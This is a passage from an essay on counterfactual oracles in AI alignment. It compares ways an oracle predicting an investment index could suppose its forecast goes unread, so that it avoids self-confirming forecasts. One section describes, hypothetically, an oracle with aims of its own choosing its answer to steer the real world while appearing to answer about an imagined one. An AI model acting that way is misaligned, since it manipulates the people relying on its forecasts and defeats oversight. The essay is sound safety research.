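Experts face the same difficulty. Most people can easily suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but a palaeontologist knows that it was about 66 million years ago and would have to discard most of the subject to suppose otherwise. It is easier to borrow a layperson's picture, but which picture depends on the purpose of the question, which in court is a fair trial. If the wrong date came from a television commentator, the purpose may be to imagine that the commentator is reliable,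 and the fossils don't matter. If the purpose is to imagine that palaeontologists are hiding the true date, the expert has to set aside what they know about their colleagues.

A reader of the post suggested giving the case to a sub-agent that has seen only the permitted evidence. Only a machine could use this remedy, because people can't unhear a remark. The sub-agent has no particular reason to think RM was in the brawl, which may be all the judge needs. It doesn't have to suppose that he stayed out of it.

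### Four readings of an unread forecast

Evidential conditioning keeps everything the oracle knows on 1 March, including that half the country is waiting for the forecast. Fires, sabotage and wars then become the likeliest reasons for the forecast not reaching them, as the mad tattooist was the likeliest cause in the tattoo example.

An intervention on reading removes the causal graph's arrows into reading and keeps the rest. It predicts an ordinary March in which thousands of people who always open the forecast fail to do so for no reason, like one of Lewis's small miracles repeated in every office. This gives the ministry its 99.999, provided that the causal graph is right. But firms that read forecasts may also be about to invest. If their plans lead them to read, the intervention leaves the plans in place, but if reading gives them the idea of investing, it removes the plans too. Data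 in which reading and planning always occur together can't show which is the cause. Bengio and colleagues give a pure case, in which nothing in the data could show whether a mass in kilograms causes the mass in pounds or the other way round. They rule out some disputed arrows by forbidding causes that come later than their effects, but a firm's reading habits and its plans may have developed together over years, so this rule may not settle which causes the other.

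Bengio and colleagues' own design cuts the graph at the oracle's output, which is safer because the output comes after all the training data and so can't have caused any of it. Setting the output to "no prediction", one of its possible values, may change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past, so the predictor can't infer a war from the lack of a prediction. To teach it this, they suggest training on statements about interventions in small causal graphs and on toy situations deliberately created so that a prediction affects the outcome.

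The cut doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions from a missing answer. Bengio and colleagues' system withholds answers that it rates as dangerous, and firms that know this could take a blank page as a warning and delay their orders. Heitzig treats a refusal to answer as a baseline that carries no information, which is right only if readers learn nothing from the refusal.

To find the closest world where the forecast goes unread, the oracle drops facts that make this unlikely, such as every bank and newspaper subscribing. It then predicts an ordinary March in a country where the forecast is obscure, and gives an answer of about 100. But this assumes a suitable measure of distance. If the measure counts separate changes, a world with one fire is closer to the real world than one where 5,000 firms each forget to look. The second world is closer if the measure counts how much ends up different,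 because the fire destroys a building and a missed email changes little.

The closest model is a forecaster who knows the economy but not how eagerly people await the forecast. Such a forecaster would assume the forecast went unread because of a full inbox, and would answer 100. It is hard to make the oracle ignorant of the right things, because records of who reads the forecast make a harmless slip look implausible, but the oracle can also use them to work out how much firms rely on the forecast, and so what they would do without it. What the oracle should imagine also depends on the purpose of the question. If the ministry's safety officer asks what would happen if nobody read the forecast, in order to plan for an emergency, the oracle should imagine a fire. A commenter on Armstrong's post said that most of the trick is getting a program to find the common-sense model, and nobody has shown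 how to do that.

### Worlds without oracles

The ministry could also ask about a world with no forecast to read, most simply one in which its own oracle doesn't exist. Rubi and Johannes object that people in that world would want one. The question is strong evidence that somebody wants to ask an oracle, so the ministry's oracle predicts that somebody builds a replacement and asks it instead. The replacement reasons the same way and predicts another replacement.

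Each further oracle in such a chain pushes the answer up, just as oracles held in reserve do. With the ministry's figures, an oracle with n successors answers

110 − 10 × 0.7ⁿ,

which is 109.7 for ten successors. If the chain has no end, the answer is 110, the self-confirming forecast that the ministry was trying to avoid. The chain takes time, however. If a replacement needs a year to build, none will be ready before June, and the first oracle can safely answer 100. The objection is much stronger for a question about the economy in twenty years.

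The oracle could break the chain by supposing that oracles are impossible. Rubi and Johannes think this would work, and that it is the only sure way to keep several such oracles from jointly settling on self-confirming forecasts. But that world would be very different from ours. They point out that people in a world without AI might still do useful research on AI alignment, but would not produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. An index of business investment would also differ, since firms would not be buying computers to run AI.

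It is also unclear which kinds of forecasting would have to be impossible. Automated trading systems already make predictions that can come true because of the trades they trigger, and people can inflate an asset bubble without machines. Ruling out all forecasting would remove most of economic life, while ruling out only some kinds would leave some influential forecasters in place.

One commenter proposed a milder supposition: oracles exist, but something like a law of nature prevents anyone from ever reading their predictions. Nobody would then bother to build a second oracle, because it would be no more useful than the first. But the ministry has read a forecast every quarter for years, so its records contradict the law. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns about this kind of contradiction, because any answer might then look valid. The oracle would again be free to choose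 among answers, and that freedom is what made self-confirming forecasts a worry. The law could instead take effect on 1 March, which contradicts nothing in the records. But then people everywhere would find that a whole class of documents had become unreadable overnight, and investment might not carry on as usual.

### A substitute forecaster

Rubi and Johannes attribute many of these problems to the oracle's absence. They suggest replacing it with a simple substitute that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The real oracle then predicts what would happen if people had received the substitute's answer. Because that answer is fixed in advance, the oracle has no incentive to favor one forecast over another, and the predicted world stays close to ours.

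Suppose the substitute always publishes 100, the figure for an ordinary quarter. Firms take a little confidence from it, and the oracle predicts 103. The ministry knows that the three points above the unread baseline come from the firms' response to the published figure. It should choose the fixed number carefully, because a substitute that always published 90 would cause an index of 90, and the oracle would correctly predict a slump. Rubi and Johannes warn against letting the oracle influence the choice of substitute, for much the same reason.

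The substitute's effect also depends on how much people in the predicted world trust it. If they know that it prints the same number every quarter, they will ignore it and look for a better forecaster, which reopens the gap. If they trust it fully, it fills the gap but moves the index. A substitute therefore can't give the ministry both satisfied readers and an undisturbed index.

The imagined world with a substitute has an advantage over the others because the ministry could sometimes make it real. In a few randomly chosen rounds, it could publish the substitute's number under the oracle's name, and grade the oracle only on those rounds. This brings back the random draw, but readers would see a forecast as usual and have no reason to panic or ask again. But the ministry would be passing off a stock figure as an expert forecast, and if readers found out, they would trust every forecast a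 little less.

### Supposing it or believing it

An oracle can predict a world in which nobody reads its answer while knowing that people will read it. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person asked who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The fight is fictional, but the person may choose an answer that impresses their friends. An oracle with aims of its own could likewise choose its answer about the imagined world to affect the real one.

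They would therefore prefer an oracle that really believes it has no readers, though they consider it much harder to build. Developers would have to find and remove the part of the system that represents its own role, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the oracle could never work out that role. Even a fact as plain as "machines can make predictions" might give it away. If this worked, the original problem could still return. An oracle that is convinced nobody reads its forecasts, but still knows about the ministry, the banks and the newspapers, has to explain why they have all stopped reading, and it would then believe in the fire or the war instead of merely supposing it.

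The choice of world matters in training because there is no result to grade if no round ever takes place in the imagined world. Rubi and Johannes fear that training might then push the oracle towards imagined worlds that are easier to predict and away from accurate ones.

### Replacing atoms

*Why are counterfactuals elusive?*, a blog post written in a training programme for alignment researchers, describes a kind of counterfactual that needs no causal graph, distance measure or purpose. We imagine replacing one chunk of atoms with another, then apply the laws of physics to calculate what happens next. We can do this even though the replacement could never happen in nature. The post compares this to changing a few cells by hand in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows fixed rules, and then restarting it.

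The result is rarely what people have in mind. Someone who wonders how yesterday's picnic would have gone in the rain changes only the weather in their mental picture and thinks the picnic through again. But if we replace a block of clear sky with a rain cloud, the picnickers see a cloud appear out of nowhere, and they react to that rather than simply to the rain. Sometimes we could insert the cloud when nobody was looking, but most everyday suppositions have many possible replacements, and perhaps none that fits.

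The post's other example is an election that Mr Smith lost. To make him win, we could change the final count, but then officials might discover the error. We could change the ballots, but then voters would be surprised to learn how they had voted. Or we could change what the voters thought beforehand, which requires many more decisions about what to change.

There are similarly several ways to imagine a forecast going unread. We could replace the file on the ministry's server with a blank one, and people would report a fault. We could alter thousands of brains so that nobody opens the file, and the next morning everybody would wonder why they hadn't. Or we could make the country indifferent to forecasts, which would mean changing years of economic history. We can use physics to work out what follows from each change, but not to decide which one the ministry meant.

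The post concludes that the hard part is ontology identification, which here means matching the concepts in people's heads with physical reality. If we had a probability distribution connecting the two, we could change "somebody read it" to "nobody read it" in a model of the official's mind, leave the neighbouring concepts alone, and find which physical worlds fit the altered mental picture. Finding those worlds is a form of conditioning, so improbable causes could return wherever the picture leaves details unspecified. An official who pictures a calm day at the ministry has ruled out a fire there, but may never have thought about the banks' computer network.

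The post also mentions averaging over many ways of bringing about a change, an idea from work on low-impact AI. An AI that has to fill a cauldron might flood the workshop. Most ways of filling a cauldron leave the floor dry, so averaging over many of them would show that the flood was unnecessary.

In the ministry's case, the result depends on the weights in the average. If we weight the possible causes of a forecast going unread by their probability, we are conditioning again, and the forecast in the invented example is 78. If we weight its four causes equally, the forecast is 73.75, which is even worse. Averaging removes the side effects of a particular cause only if most of the weight falls on causes without such effects, and somebody has to choose those weights in advance.

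### The remedies compared

Rubi and Johannes conclude that the counterfactuals people have some idea how to implement are less safe than some that nobody knows how to implement. The table compares the remedies with the random erasure and the two rules that cause the problem.

| What the oracle supposes | Assumed cause | Remaining strangeness | Does anyone know how to train for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
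| The likeliest cause | Whatever most probably keeps everyone from reading | Fire or worse, if readers are eager | Not directly; grading unread rounds rewards the average over causes |
| Evidential conditioning | All possible causes, weighted by probability | A mixture of ordinary days and disasters | Yes, by grading every unread round |
| Intervention on reading | None | Thousands of people ignore the forecast for no reason | Only with a trusted causal graph, or a random draw that does the cutting |
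| Intervention on the output | None; the oracle gives no prediction | Readers may take the silence as a warning | Bengio and colleagues propose a method, but accuracy is an open problem |
| Closest world | The smallest change that makes sense | Depends on the measure of distance | No, because nobody has supplied the measure |
| Closest model | Whatever a less informed forecaster would assume | The oracle ignores facts that may matter | No general method; people must choose the model |
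| No such oracle | The oracle doesn't exist | People build another | Only from data that predate the oracle |
| Oracles are impossible | A different world from the start | Much of the economy is different too | No |
| Substitute oracle | People read a fixed answer instead | The fixed answer moves the index | Possibly, by publishing the substitute at random |
| Replaced atoms | A break in the laws of physics | People notice the break | No |
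| Random erasure | A draw unrelated to anything else | Alarm or repeated questions, if erasures are very rare | Yes; the small network in the 26-company experiment learned this way |
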